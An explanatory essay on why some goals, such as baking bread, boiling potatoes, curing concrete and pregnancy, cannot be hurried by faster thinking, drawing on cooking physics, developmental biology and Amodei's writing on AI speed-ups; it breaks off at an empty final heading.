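# Goals That Faster Thinking Cannot Hurry: Cooking, Gestation and Other Tasks Limited by Physical Time

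## What makes a goal time-bound?

A time-bound goal has a minimum duration that faster thinking alone does not shorten. Examples include cooking a meal, growing a tree and finding out whether a drug prevents fractures. Until recently there was little reason to study such goals as a class, because human thinking was also slow and expensive, and little was gained by separating a project's hours of thought from its hours of waiting. But if artificial intelligence can read, reason, design and write many times faster than a person, the length of a project will depend on its other steps, which differ greatly between proving a theorem and curing a disease.

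Saying that faster thinking cannot hurry a goal is a much weaker claim than saying that nothing can, though the two are easily confused. For example, a cook cannot make a stew cook sooner by thinking faster, but may be able to use a pressure cooker.

### One loaf, taken apart

Bread is a convenient first example because bakers write down how long each step takes. For a plain white loaf, Hamel, in *King Arthur's Classic White Sandwich Bread*, allows 15 minutes of preparation, a first rise of 60 to 90 minutes, a second rise of 60 to 90 minutes in the pan, and 35 to 40 minutes in the oven. The stated total of 2 hours 50 minutes is the sum of the shortest times. The longest times add up to 3 hours 55 minutes, and neither total includes cooling.

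Some of those minutes are *thinking time*, the part of a task spent reading, reasoning, deciding, designing and writing. The baker probably needs less than five minutes of it to read the recipe and judge how much water to add, since flour absorbs more in a dry winter than in a humid summer.

Nearly all the rest is *process time*, the time that a physical, chemical or biological process takes once someone has started it. Yeast has to make enough gas to lift the dough, and heat has to reach the middle of the loaf. Kneading is also process time, even though it keeps the baker busy, because it takes minutes to change the dough physically and even a cleverer baker would have to do it.

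*Queue time* is time spent waiting for a person, machine or office that is busy. A baker alone at home has no queue time, but one who shares a kitchen may wait 40 minutes for a neighbour to finish. A second kitchen would remove that wait.

*Stipulated time* is a duration set by a rule or definition. For example, the International Labour Organisation's *Night Work (Bakeries) Convention, 1925* required countries that ratified it to forbid making bread and pastry at night, defined as at least seven consecutive hours that normally included 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. The ban covered owners as well as employees, but not households baking for themselves. There were exceptions, including for some preparatory work, but a commercial baker who could not use them and started Hamel's recipe at 5 a.m. would have had the first loaf at 7:50. It could have been ready by 6 if the law had allowed an earlier start. A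 stipulated time can also be withdrawn, unlike the time yeast needs, and the organisation has since shelved the convention.

Speed can also be measured in two ways. *Latency* is the time from the start to the finish of one item, here 2 hours 50 minutes. *Throughput* is the number of items finished per unit of time, and a large bakery may produce several thousand loaves an hour even though each takes hours to make. A relation from queueing theory, which Little and Graves derive, connects the two: the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. A bakery that starts 5,000 loaves an hour and needs four hours for each has about 20,000 in progress at any moment. A baker can therefore raise throughput as far as space and money allow, but this does not shorten the wait for a customer who orders one loaf.

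### Four ways to speed a task

Someone who wants the loaf sooner can think faster, add people or machines in parallel, push the existing process harder, or switch to a different one. Thinking faster saves at most the five minutes spent thinking.

Adding people or machines greatly increases throughput and shortens queues, but it does very little to reduce the time it takes to make a single loaf of bread, because the steps must happen in order and the whole loaf has to rise before any of it can be baked. Other tasks are easier to divide. Ten people can peel a sack of potatoes in roughly a tenth of the time one person needs. Peeling is time-bound because it takes hardly any thinking, yet adding people easily speeds it up.

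Bread dough rises much faster with more warmth or more yeast. In Hamel's variant for bakers who are short of yeast, which uses 1 teaspoon instead of 2¼, the two rises take about six hours in all at a room temperature of 65 to 70°F and about three at 85 to 88°F. The ordinary recipe, with the full amount of yeast, needs only two to three hours for both. Industrial bakers are faster still. *Effects of sourdough and yeast fermented breads consumption on glycaemia* (Starowicz, Domínguez-Soberanes and colleagues, 2026), a review that also covers how manufacturers make bread, gives 20 to 45 minutes for the first proof and 30 to 60 for the second, in humid air at up to 38°C, for a total of 50 to 105 minutes.

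Dough can get too warm, however. Its surface turns soft and sticky, which makes it hard to handle, and it proves too fast. *Chorleywood Bread Process* (Tucker, 2019) puts the ideal dough temperature for industrial mixing at around 30°C. Where the mixer heats the dough beyond that, bakers fit a cooling jacket to slow the process down.

Tucker describes a case of changing the process itself. In older breadmaking methods, the dough develops over many hours of fermentation. In 1961, scientists at a British research association in Chorleywood replaced most of that wait with about three minutes of very intense mixing, which puts a set amount of energy (around 11 watt-hours per kilogram) into the dough. They also added vitamin C and a little hard fat to help the dough withstand such rapid change. The bakery no longer needs space for containers of slowly fermenting dough. At 5,000 loaves an hour,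 each hour of fermentation removed frees the floor space taken up by 5,000 loaves' worth of dough.

Turning flour into sliced bread still takes just under four hours. The Chorleywood scientists removed one long step, but the loaf still has to prove, bake and cool before anyone can slice it. When people speed up a project by removing one wait, most of the remaining time is often spent on waits they had overlooked.

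A goal is time-bound if faster thinking cannot hurry it. The definition doesn't depend on whether adding people, pushing the process harder or changing the process would help, and a goal that resists one of these does not reliably resist the others. Extra people speed up peeling. Warmth and new machinery speed up bread-making, up to a point. So far, none of the three can speed up a pregnancy by more than a little.

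### Two tests

Two thought experiments help classify a new case. The first is to estimate how long the task would take if all the thinking were instant and free. The second is to estimate how long it would take if workers and equipment were also unlimited.

The table applies both tests to Hamel's shortest timings in a shared kitchen. The 40 minutes of queueing and five minutes of thinking are illustrative; the other figures follow the recipe.

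| Part of the job | Kind of time | Minutes now | Thinking instant | Workers and equipment also unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the kitchen | Queue | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Reading and deciding | Thinking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixing and kneading | Process | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two rises | Process | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Baking | Process | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | | 210 | 205 | 165 |

Instant thinking shortens the job by about 2%, while a free kitchen shortens it far more. When a task looks slow by nature, a good part of the delay is quite often a queue. Neither instant thinking nor more bakers or kitchen space can shorten stipulated time, such as a required wait until five o'clock, but the wait may disappear if the people who made the rule change it.

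Both tests hold the method fixed. "Unlimited equipment" means any number of ordinary ovens, but not an oven that nobody has invented. "Instant thinking" covers only the thinking that the task now contains. It excludes thinking that might find a better method, the kind that produced Chorleywood's mixer. Without this restriction the tests would be useless, because a new idea might remove almost any wait, and we couldn't tell which ones.

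### Fixed for the method, or fixed for the goal

A whole potato takes a while to boil because heat has to travel to its centre, but that time depends on the method. A cook who wants soft potato can cut it into cubes and eat much sooner. A promise to do something every week for ten years is different because the ten years are part of the goal. A person or machine that thinks a million times faster would still need ten years to keep the promise, and no cleverer method could shorten that, because anything quicker would be a different achievement.

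Most durations that people take for granted, including some traditional ones, depend on the method and can be shortened by changing it. Sourdough needs a live culture of bacteria and yeasts. Starowicz and colleagues report that a baker who starts one from only flour and water must feed it daily for 7 to 15 days before it is acid enough to use, while a baker who adds selected strains can use it in 24 to 48 hours. The extra days are spent waiting for wild microbes to establish themselves. Soda bread requires no fermentation at all.

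Soda bread also shows where the distinction gets difficult, because it could count as the same goal reached faster or as a different goal. Someone who is hungry will say it is the same, but the baker Ken Forkish would presumably disagree. He says in WPR's *For Great Bread, Be Patient* that nobody can make a good bread dough in two hours, and he recommends starting one of his loaves about a day ahead, although very little of that day is active work. Hamel, whose dough is in the oven after little more than two hours, evidently has a different loaf in mind. The two may agree about yeast, but they disagree about what counts as good bread, and the minimum duration depends on that.

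A description can make any goal look impossible to hurry by including the usual duration ("a loaf that has risen overnight"), or make it look quick by being loose enough ("something to eat"). A fair check is to ask the person who wants the thing whether they would be satisfied with a version that arrived sooner but was otherwise identical. The duration is part of the goal if they would say they had been given something else, and part of the method if the early version would satisfy them.

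A duration that is fixed for a method can still be hard to change, because that method may be the only one anyone knows. The idea of having a child doesn't require nine months, but nobody has another method. Whether a faster one exists may be an open scientific question.

### Why the economics of AI asks

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is an attempt to estimate what very capable AI could achieve in its first five to ten years. Amodei argued that superior intelligence would not transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments on living things take time. He found it just as implausible that existing limits from data or social habits would keep AI from adding much.

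Amodei reached a middle position by borrowing an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings, and it depends on what else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed that people ask the same of intelligence: how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, highlighted this passage. Amodei's own answer, which he calls a guess, lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do, not all of which involve time.

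The speed of the outside world plainly limits how fast some goals can be reached. Cells and animals run at their own pace, and hardware, people and existing software are slow to respond. Experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last, so the waits add up. Amodei concludes that a large project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum length that more intelligence cannot reduce. In the terms used above, this is mostly process time, with some queueing when the work has to wait for another person's reply.

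Needing data is a different limit from needing time. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a far more intelligent physicist with the same measurements couldn't choose either. This shortage of data becomes a wait only when someone sets out to build the larger accelerator that would supply it.

Intrinsic complexity limits prediction and affects time only indirectly. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. When nobody can predict an outcome, the only way left to learn it is to wait for it to happen.

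Some constraints from humans only cause delay. Legal requirements on clinical trials include set periods of time, and people's unwillingness to change their habits causes less definite delays. Other constraints prohibit things that a well-behaved AI would not do at all, such as harming people, and no amount of waiting lifts them.

Likewise, only some physical laws set a minimum time. The speed of light limits how quickly a message can arrive, but Amodei's other examples concern quantity or possibility: how many transistors fit on a square centimetre of chip, how much energy it takes to erase a bit, and the impossibility of unstirring a pudding. He regards only physical laws as absolute, and expects intelligence to find ways around many of the other limits in the long run.

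Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, similarly separates thinking from waiting. Liang models the mental effort people spend directing AI systems and excludes the additional delays from laboratory experiments, clinical trials, shipping and regulatory approval. Even if an AI designed a perfect drug in seconds, the trials would still take years. Liang also gives a reason to think the first test is too generous. As long as some fixed share of the decisions in a task is new to the AI, people have to specify what they want and check what they get, and this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Liang acknowledges that the model's assumptions build in this proportionality and that an AI able to learn during a task could break it. But today's projects do include thinking that people have not handed over to AI, and that thinking still happens at human speed.

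Amodei assumes that powerful AI will take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks, starts from the same definition of powerful AI. The range is based on AI systems in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He had noticed that larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. The estimate covers only thinking time, and he adds that the physical world or other software may slow such a system down. Baking a loaf in an empty kitchen involves five minutes of thinking, which a speed-up of 10 cuts to 30 seconds and a speed-up of 100 cuts to three. The two results differ by only 27 seconds, in a job that takes 2 hours 50 minutes.

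## Why does cooking take as long as it does?

Heat takes most of a loaf's 35 minutes in the oven to reach the middle. The oven heats the crust directly, but inside solid food heat spreads mainly by conduction, from each warm layer to the cooler one next to it. Once part of the food is hot, the chemical reactions that cook it take more time. A shortcut that speeds up the heating may do little to speed up the reactions, and vice versa.

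### Getting heat to the middle

A piece of food that is twice as thick takes about four times as long to heat through. Varlamov, Zhou and Chen (2018) explain why in *Boiling, steaming or rinsing?* by considering heat entering a slab. Doubling the thickness puts twice as much material behind each square centimetre of surface, so the slab needs twice as much heat. The same temperature difference is also spread over twice the distance, so heat flows in at half the rate and the slab takes four times as long to heat.

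Cooking time t follows t ∝ L²/α, where L is the food's thickness and α is its *thermal diffusivity*, which is how well it conducts heat divided by how much heat it takes to warm a given volume by one degree. Many wet foods have a diffusivity close to that of water, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ m²/s. The formula has no term for skill or attention, so identical potatoes in identical pans of boiling water take equally long for a chef and a beginner, whether or not anyone watches them.

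Skill speeds up cooking only by changing what happens at the food's surface. *The mathematics of burger flipping* (Thiffeault, 2022) models a patty 1 cm thick on a plate at 200°C. The patty cooks through in 283 seconds if it is never turned. Turning it is quicker, and frequent turning comes close to heating both sides at once. But even with perfect timing and unlimited flips, the patty cooks only about 29% faster than with a single flip. A very fast thinker could work out the ideal timing but could not use flipping to shorten the cooking any further.

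Stirring also helps heat a soup, because the moving liquid carries heat with it, but it doesn't help with solids such as potatoes, in which nothing flows. *Culinary fluid mechanics and other currents in food science* (2022) gives the Péclet number, the ratio of the time heat would need to spread by conduction to the time the flow needs to carry it.

### A potato as a sphere

Suppose that a potato is a perfect sphere of radius R, that it starts at 20°C throughout, and that boiling water keeps its surface at exactly 100°C. Call it done when the centre reaches 80°C. The exact solution for the temperature at the centre is an infinite series, but after the first few minutes every term except the first is tiny. Dropping the rest gives:

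t ≈ (R² / π²α) × ln[2(T_surface − T_start) / (T_surface − T_centre)]

The logarithm here is ln(2 × 80 / 20), or about 2.08. For a radius of 3 cm, R²/π²α is about 651 seconds, so the potato takes about 23 minutes. A potato with a radius of 1.5 cm takes a quarter as long, under 6 minutes.

Keeping only the first term shifts the calculated temperature by less than a tenth of a degree. The assumptions matter more. Real potatoes are lumpy, and 80°C is a somewhat arbitrary definition of done. In *Cooking Potatoes*, Chen describes a laboratory class in Auckland where engineering students boil whole potatoes and cut them open. They found a sharp line between the cooked and raw regions, at about 65°C. If 65°C at the centre counts as done, the 3 cm potato needs only about 16 minutes. However, Chen also cites measurements in which starch begins to swell and soften (gelatinise) at 57 to 59°C and finishes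 only at 94 to 95°C.

### Eggs, turkeys and a cake

Cooks are more likely to know what food weighs than to know its radius. For pieces of the same shape and density, mass grows with the cube of the radius, so R² grows with mass to the power 2/3. Williams, in *The science of boiling an egg*, uses this in a formula for soft-boiling:

t = [M^(2/3) c ρ^(1/3) / (K π² (4π/3)^(2/3))] × ln[0.76 (T_egg − T_water) / (T_yolk − T_water)]

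M is the egg's mass, c its specific heat capacity, ρ its density and K its thermal conductivity. The equation is the potato formula rewritten in terms of mass, with 0.76 in place of 2 because Williams wants to know when the edge of the yolk, rather than the centre of the egg, reaches about 63°C. A 57 g egg takes four and a half minutes from the fridge or three and a half from room temperature, and a 67 g egg from the fridge takes five.

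Roasting times follow roughly the same power of mass. Symmetry's *The Panofsky turkey constant* (2008) reports that the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky was dissatisfied with the usual rule of 30 minutes per pound. For a stuffed turkey at 325°F (163°C), he replaced it with t = W^(2/3)/1.5, where t is in hours and W in pounds, choosing the 1.5 to fit experience. His formula gives about 4 hours 15 minutes for a 16-pound bird, compared with eight hours under the old rule. Jin, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Physics in turkey cooking*, derived the formula under some approximations.

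These rules work best for solid food of roughly the same shape. *From Baking a Cake to Solving the Schrodinger Equation* uses a conduction model to predict that a small, deep cake will bake in about 85 minutes, but the real cake took 26. Batter contains water and gas that can move and carry heat, which may explain part of the difference.

### Cooking as a chemical reaction

A slice of beef 1 mm thick takes ten seconds to cook in a hotpot, although heat reaches its middle in about half a second. Varlamov and colleagues conclude that the proteins need the rest of that time to change shape. They compare the slice with a meatball made from the same amount of beef, which has a radius of about 1 cm. If cooking time depended only on heating, the meatball would take 400 times as long as the slice, but it takes about five minutes, or 30 times as long. The meatball needs those ten seconds too, but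 they are a small part of its cooking time. The ten seconds is a diner's rough timing, so the estimate for the reaction is equally rough.

Such reactions speed up steeply as the temperature rises. The *Arrhenius equation* gives the rate as k = A e^(−E/R_gT), where T is the absolute temperature, R_g is the gas constant, A is a constant for the reaction and E is the activation energy, the energy molecules need to react. Few molecules have that much energy at any moment, but a modest rise in temperature greatly increases the number that do. Petrou, Roulia and Tampouris (2002), in *The Use of the Arrhenius Equation in the Study of Deterioration*, estimated activation energies from ordinary cooking times by plotting the logarithm of the time against 1/T. Manufacturers use the same relation to estimate how products will age, by storing them at high temperatures.

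*Study on the Cooking-rate Equation Including the Thermal Property of Spherical Potato* (Kubota and Hosaka, 1981) reports an activation energy of 29.4 kilocalories per mole for cooking potatoes. According to its equation, potato held at 100°C is 90% cooked after about five and a half minutes, but at 80°C this takes about 52 minutes. So the centre of the potato in the worked example is hot after 23 minutes but still fairly firm. Softening involves pectin, which helps hold plant cells together, as well as starch. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Impact of Starch–Pectin Interactions on the Textural Properties*, boiled two varieties and found that pectin broke down as the potatoes lost their hardness.

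Reaction time also affects how long eggs take to cook on mountains. Water boils at a lower temperature there, and Williams's formula allows for this. But someone at the Mount Washington Observatory, at 1,917 metres, reported needing five minutes for a "three-minute egg", a longer delay than the formula predicts. Williams attributes the difference to the formula's assumption that egg sets at one fixed temperature, when the real reactions run more slowly in cooler water.

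The effect is just as strong when the aim is to kill bacteria. According to *Processing sous vide*, from the Institute of Food Technologists, an inch-thick cut of meat needs 59 minutes in a water bath at 66°C, but 257 minutes at 55°C.

### Why a hotter oven stops helping

A hotter oven bakes a potato faster, but only up to a point. A lesson sheet from Hofstra University gives baking times of 90 minutes at 163°C, 75 at 177°C and 45 at 205°C. But University of Michigan's *Baking kinetics plots*, which track how far the cooked region has spread inward, show almost no difference between 400 and 450°F (204 and 232°C). The page suggests that anything hotter would probably just burn the skin. Its data are rough, and at 300°F the cooked region even appears to shrink after 25 minutes, but the result makes physical sense. While the inside is wet, boiling water keeps it from getting much above 100°C,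 but the skin dries out and can get far hotter. Browning and burning also speed up steeply with temperature, so the outside chars before the middle has heated through.

Eggs are harder still, because the white sets properly at about 85°C and the yolk is best at 65°C. Lorig (2026), in *How to Cook a Soft-Boiled Egg Optimally*, calculated that boiling an egg once and resting it briefly can bring both parts to the right temperature in about eight minutes, but that the white reaches nearly 95°C on the way. Lorig then looked for a schedule in which neither part ever exceeds its target, and found one that takes nearly 21 minutes: 17 minutes in water at 65°C, 66 seconds of boiling, and then an ice bath. Lorig does not prove that this is the fastest such schedule.

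In *A meticulous thermodynamic recipe for cooking eggs*, Sieben reports on an earlier 32-minute method from Ernesto Di Maio and colleagues in Naples. Lorig objects that the white of the Naples egg is only 43°C when cooking ends. This seems unfair, since the white in Lorig's own method ends at about 20°C, and in both cases it has already been hot enough to set. Both of these carefully designed methods take longer than plain boiling.

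### Four shortcuts

Cutting food up and cooking it under pressure both speed up the existing process. A pressure cooker lets water reach about 120°C before it boils. If Kubota and Hosaka's equation still holds at that temperature, potato softens about 7.5 times as fast as at 100°C. The table applies their equation to the centre of the spherical potato as it warms up, and leaves out the time the cooker takes to build up and release pressure.

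| Radius | Water temperature | Centre reaches 80°C | Centre is 90% cooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 100°C | 23 min | 38 min |
| 3 cm | 120°C | 17 min | 27 min |
| 1.5 cm | 100°C | 6 min | 15 min |
| 1.5 cm | 120°C | 4 min | 8½ min |

The exact times depend on the diffusivity, but the pattern doesn't. Kubota and Hosaka's own value is about a third higher than the one used here, and would reduce the 38 minutes to about 31. Pressure makes the reaction 7.5 times as fast and still produces a boiled potato that most people would accept. But the large potato is ready only about 30% sooner, because most of the wait was for heat to arrive. Pressure saves a larger share of the time on the small potato, where the reaction accounts for more of the wait.

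Cutting has the opposite limitation. The centre of a 2 cm cube reaches 80°C in about three and a half minutes, and smaller cubes heat faster, but potato cut to any size still needs several minutes at 100°C to soften. Cutting can also change the dish. It makes hardly any difference to mash, but cubes can't replace a jacket potato.

Microwaves heat wet food directly to a depth of a centimetre or so, so much less of the heat has to be conducted in from the surface. Warming the 3 cm potato by 80 degrees takes roughly 35 kilojoules, which an oven putting 800 watts into the food could supply in under a minute. Real potatoes take several minutes, partly because the heating is uneven and partly because softening still takes just as long. The inside is much like that of a baked potato, but the skin stays soft, so people who like it crisp will not consider it a baked potato.

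Precooking moves the cooking to an earlier time without shortening it. When restaurants parboil potatoes in the morning, or factories sell them tinned or as instant mash, customers wait only for reheating or finishing, provided someone has correctly predicted how many potatoes people will want. Cooked food can also change before it is served. Chen notes that its starch molecules can form crystals again as it ages, and a reheated potato often has a noticeably different texture.

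### Concrete

Concrete hardens through reactions between cement and water, which continue for months. The water is in the mix from the start, so nothing has to soak in. But the reactions produce heat, which has to escape. A wall one metre thick loses most of this heat in a day or two. By the square law, a wall ten metres thick takes a hundred times as long, so dam builders pour separate blocks and run cold water through pipes inside them.

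Diffusion inside each grain also accounts for some of the time cement takes to harden. As a grain reacts, it forms a coating that slows the reaction because water has to get through it to reach the rest of the grain. Makers of rapid-hardening cement grind it more finely, much as a cook cuts a potato into smaller pieces.

Builders usually measure concrete's strength 28 days after casting. They make cubes or cylinders from the same batch as the structure, keep them under standard conditions, moist and at around 20°C, and then crush them in a press to find how much pressure they can bear. The structure itself may be weaker than these samples if the site was cold or dry. Ordinary concrete often has about two-thirds of its 28-day strength after a week, and it keeps getting stronger after the test. The hardening is process time, but the choice of 28 days is a convention and therefore stipulated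 time, like the legal minimum age for whisky. Builders can usually remove the moulds and continue building long before day 28.

Factories that make concrete beams or pipes want to reuse their moulds the next morning, so many of them heat the concrete with steam. They typically let it set for a few hours, warm it gradually to 60 or 70°C and keep it there overnight. Engineers often assume an activation energy of around 40 kilojoules per mole for cement, about a third of the figure for potatoes. On that assumption, the reactions run about nine times as fast at 65°C as at 20°C, so 12 hours of steam hardens the concrete about as much as four or five days at 20°C.

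Heat makes concrete harden faster, but usually leaves it weaker at 28 days than the same mix cured at ordinary temperatures. The difference is often about a tenth, though it varies a lot with the cement and the heating schedule. Fast reactions leave a dense coating around the cement grains, which keeps water from reaching the cement inside, and larger pores between the grains. Temperatures much above 70°C can also set off a delayed reaction that cracks the concrete months or years later. A factory can make up for the lost strength by using more cement in the mix, which costs more.

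## Why can gestation and growth not be hurried by more effort?

Steam can harden concrete overnight, but extra builders cannot make it set faster. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used pregnancy as an example of a task that extra workers cannot speed up. He remarked in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that bearing a child takes nine months however many women a manager assigns to it. He was criticising managers who measured work in "man-months", as if people and months were interchangeable. They roughly are for peeling potatoes, but not for work whose steps must happen in order.

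### Nine pregnancies

Suppose nine women become pregnant a month apart. The first gives birth after nine months, and one more baby arrives each month until the ninth is born, 17 months after the start. If someone new became pregnant every month, the births would continue at that rate, with nine pregnancies always under way.

If nine women start pregnancies a month apart, throughput reaches one baby a month, but latency is still nine months. If all nine started together, they would have nine babies at the end of month nine and none before. A manager who saw only the monthly figures from the staggered pregnancies might wrongly conclude that nine women can produce a baby in a month.

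### What fills the nine months

If cell division were the only limit, gestation would take about six weeks instead of nine months. A newborn has roughly two trillion cells, which a fertilised egg could produce in 41 doublings. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, that human cells divide about once a day.

A baby's cells must also form organs and other parts, many of which can form only after others. The time oxygen takes to diffuse through tissue grows with the square of the distance, as it does for heat in a potato, so an embryo more than about a millimetre thick needs blood circulation. The heart therefore starts beating about three weeks after conception, when most organs have barely begun to form.

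The backbone also forms in sequence, starting as pairs of tissue blocks called somites that appear one pair at a time from head to tail. A repeating cycle of gene activity, the *segmentation clock*, controls the timing. In a commentary on research into this clock, Naganathan and Grzymkowski (2021) put the interval between pairs at about 2.5 hours in mice and 5 hours in humans. A mouse forms 65 pairs, which takes nearly a week. More cells wouldn't shorten this, because the pairs have to form in order.

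The mother's energy supply matters more in the last three months of pregnancy, when she needs roughly 450 extra kilocalories a day. A fetus growing three times as fast could need up to 1,350, which would bring her total to around 3,500, or about two and a half times what her body uses at rest. Studies of endurance athletes suggest that people can't sustain much more than this for months, probably because the gut can't absorb food any faster. Friends can cook for her, but she has to digest all the food herself, and what reaches the fetus has to cross the placenta. Twins, who share one mother's supply, usually grow more slowly than single babies towards the end of pregnancy.

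### Why mice are faster

A mouse pregnancy lasts about 20 days. Mouse and human embryos go through many of the same steps in the same order, and biologists can watch some of those steps in stem cells grown in a dish.

*Species-specific developmental timing is associated with differences in protein stability* (Rayon, Stamataki and colleagues, 2020) describes growing motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles, from mouse and human embryonic stem cells. Once the cells had reached an equivalent stage, the researchers gave them the same chemical signals and tracked their gene activity. The same genes turned on in the same order, but the human cells took about 2.5 times as long. A marker of finished motor neurons appeared after two to three days in mouse cells and about six days in human cells.

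For cells in a dish, the closest equivalent to more effort is a stronger signal to develop. Rayon and colleagues gave human cells larger doses of the signal that directs them to become motor neurons, but the cells developed no faster. The researchers also tested mouse cells carrying a human copy of OLIG2, a gene needed to make these neurons. The human gene turned on after one day, as a mouse gene would, instead of the two to three days it takes in human cells, so something about the cell as a whole was setting the pace.

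Proteins lasted longer in the human cells than in the mouse cells. Half of the newly made protein was gone after 18 or 19 hours in human cells, compared with about 8 in mouse cells. Some proteins hold a cell in its current state by keeping other genes switched off, so the next step starts later if they last longer. In the team's computer model, halving the rate of protein breakdown slowed development by about 2.5 times without changing the order of events. The human cells also took about 28 hours to divide, compared with 11 for the mouse cells, although both averages are quite uncertain.

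Later measurements showed a smaller gap in protein lifetimes. *Proteasome-dependent protein degradation shapes developmental tempo in mouse and human neural progenitors* (Nakanoh, Stamataki and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,402 proteins made by both mice and humans, and found that the human versions typically last about 1.5 times as long. Research described by the European Molecular Biology Laboratory found the same tendency across about 4,000 proteins. If the earlier model is right, a 1.5-fold gap explains only part of the difference in pace. Nakanoh and colleagues also found that mouse cells make protein about twice as fast as human cells, which may explain some of the rest.

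### Changing the tempo in a dish

The segmentation clock is convenient for experiments because one cycle takes only a few hours. The gene Hes7 makes a protein that switches the gene off. Cells then break the protein down, the gene comes back on and the cycle repeats. Matsuda, Lázaro and Ebisuya (2025), in *Metabolic activities are selective modulators for individual segmentation clock processes*, measured the cycle using cells that glow each time the gene comes on. It took 152 minutes in mouse cells and 325 minutes in human cells.

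Metabolism, the chemistry by which cells obtain and use energy, was a likely explanation. Diaz-Cuadros, Miettinen and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic regulation of species-specific developmental rates*, found that mouse cells have a higher metabolic rate for their mass than human cells. When the team blocked part of the machinery cells use for respiration, the clock slowed. When they made human cells produce a bacterial enzyme that regenerates NAD⁺, a molecule that respiration depends on, the human clock ran faster. But Naganathan and Grzymkowski note that the clock ran no faster in human cells with extra ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell.

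Iwata and colleagues reported a similar effect in neurons in 2023. *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models* reports that stimulating the mitochondria, the structures in which respiration takes place, made human neurons mature sooner, both in a dish and in living animals. Suppressing the mitochondria slowed maturation in mouse neurons.

However, metabolic rate doesn't explain the differences between species in general. Lázaro and colleagues (2023), in *A stem cell zoo uncovers intracellular scaling of developmental tempo across mammals*, compared the clocks of six mammals, including rabbits, cattle and rhinoceroses. The clock's period was longer in species that take longer to form an embryo, but it wasn't clearly related to body weight or metabolic rate.

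Matsuda and colleagues tested whether metabolism controls every part of the clock. A drug that blocks the breakdown of sugar slowed the making and removal of the Hes7 protein. A drug that blocks respiration delayed a separate step in processing the gene's message. Each drug alone lengthened the mouse cycle to around 200 minutes, and a combination lengthened it to 287, most of the way to the length of the human cycle. Long exposure to such combinations often killed the cells. The team suspects that evolution adjusted several processes separately, in which case there may be no single control that speeds up the whole clock.

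Different processes also seem to depend on different rates. Diaz-Cuadros and colleagues found that blocking protein breakdown had little effect on the segmentation clock. But when Nakanoh and colleagues increased the activity of the proteasome, the cell's main machinery for breaking down proteins, more human cells had become neurons by days six and eight. Diaz-Cuadros and Olivier Pourquié had suggested that protein breakdown might matter more for events that take days than for those that take hours. *Cross-species comparisons and in vitro models to study tempo in development* gives a similar explanation of why the lifetime of messenger RNA, which carries instructions from genes, affects the clock but hardly affects motor neurons. RNA turns over within minutes or hours, so changing its lifetime makes more difference to a two-hour cycle than to a three-day process.

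These experiments have slowed mouse cells almost to human pace, but apparently nobody has yet brought human cells up to mouse pace.

Speeding up a whole embryo is harder, because its parts have to develop at matching rates. Ebisuya and Briscoe (2018), in *What does time mean in development?*, describe mice in which researchers had genetically accelerated the segmentation clock. The embryos formed more somites, but smaller ones, because the clock ran faster than the body grew. *Dynamics of the Mammalian Placental Metabolome in Placentogenesis and Embryonic Development* reports an attempt to speed up cultured mouse embryos by adding NAD(H). The treated embryos averaged 4.25 pairs of somites against 3.25 for the others, but with only four embryos in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

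Warmth speeds up nearly everything at once, and insects, fish and frogs develop faster when they are warmer. According to Matsuda and colleagues, most biochemical reactions run two to three times as fast when the temperature rises by ten degrees. But mammals keep their embryos at an almost constant temperature, and one extra degree would speed reactions up by only 7 to 12%. High fever early in pregnancy also raises the risk of defects in the brain and spine.

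Even if a human embryo developed at a mouse's pace, pregnancy would probably still take most of the nine months. A mouse pregnancy slowed by 2.5 times to match the human pace would last only 50 days, whereas a human pregnancy lasts about 266 days from conception. Much of the remaining difference is presumably growth, since a newborn mouse weighs about a gram and a newborn human over three kilograms.

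### Ending early

Doctors count pregnancy from the last menstrual period, which makes full term about 40 weeks. A baby born at 24 weeks still has the lungs, gut and brain of a 24-week fetus, and has to continue developing in an incubator. Such babies often go home around their due date, so being born early saves very little time.

The harm from very early birth can be severe. Bell and colleagues (2022) followed nearly 11,000 babies born at 22 to 28 weeks in American academic hospitals. About 11% of those born at 22 weeks survived to leave hospital, compared with 94% of those born at 28 weeks. The 22-week figure includes babies whom doctors did not actively treat. Among those they did, about 30% survived. The team fully assessed some of the survivors born before 27 weeks at about age two. Roughly half of these children had no more than mild impairment, and about a fifth had severe impairment.

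Doctors can slightly hurry one part of development, the maturing of the baby's lungs, by giving the mother steroid injections. They often do this when a very early birth looks likely, usually over about a day. The injections reduce breathing problems and deaths, but repeated courses can lower birth weight. The treatment is worthwhile because the baby is likely to arrive early anyway, and doctors don't recommend it as a way to shorten a healthy pregnancy.

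An artificial womb changes where development happens. In 2017, a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia placed premature lambs in sealed bags of warm fluid. Each lamb's own heart pumped blood through tubes from its umbilical cord to a device that supplied oxygen. The lambs entered the bags at 105 to 120 days of gestation, which lasts about 147 days in sheep. Their lungs were then about as mature as those of a human fetus at 23 or 24 weeks.

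The bags supported lambs for up to four weeks, during which they grew and their lungs and brains developed roughly as they would have in a ewe. A lamb that went in at 107 days and stayed for 28 was therefore about as mature as any other lamb at 135 days. Moving it to a bag shortened the ewe's pregnancy without speeding up the lamb's development. If such a device ever worked from conception, running several at once would not produce the first baby any sooner.

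### Growth that people have shortened

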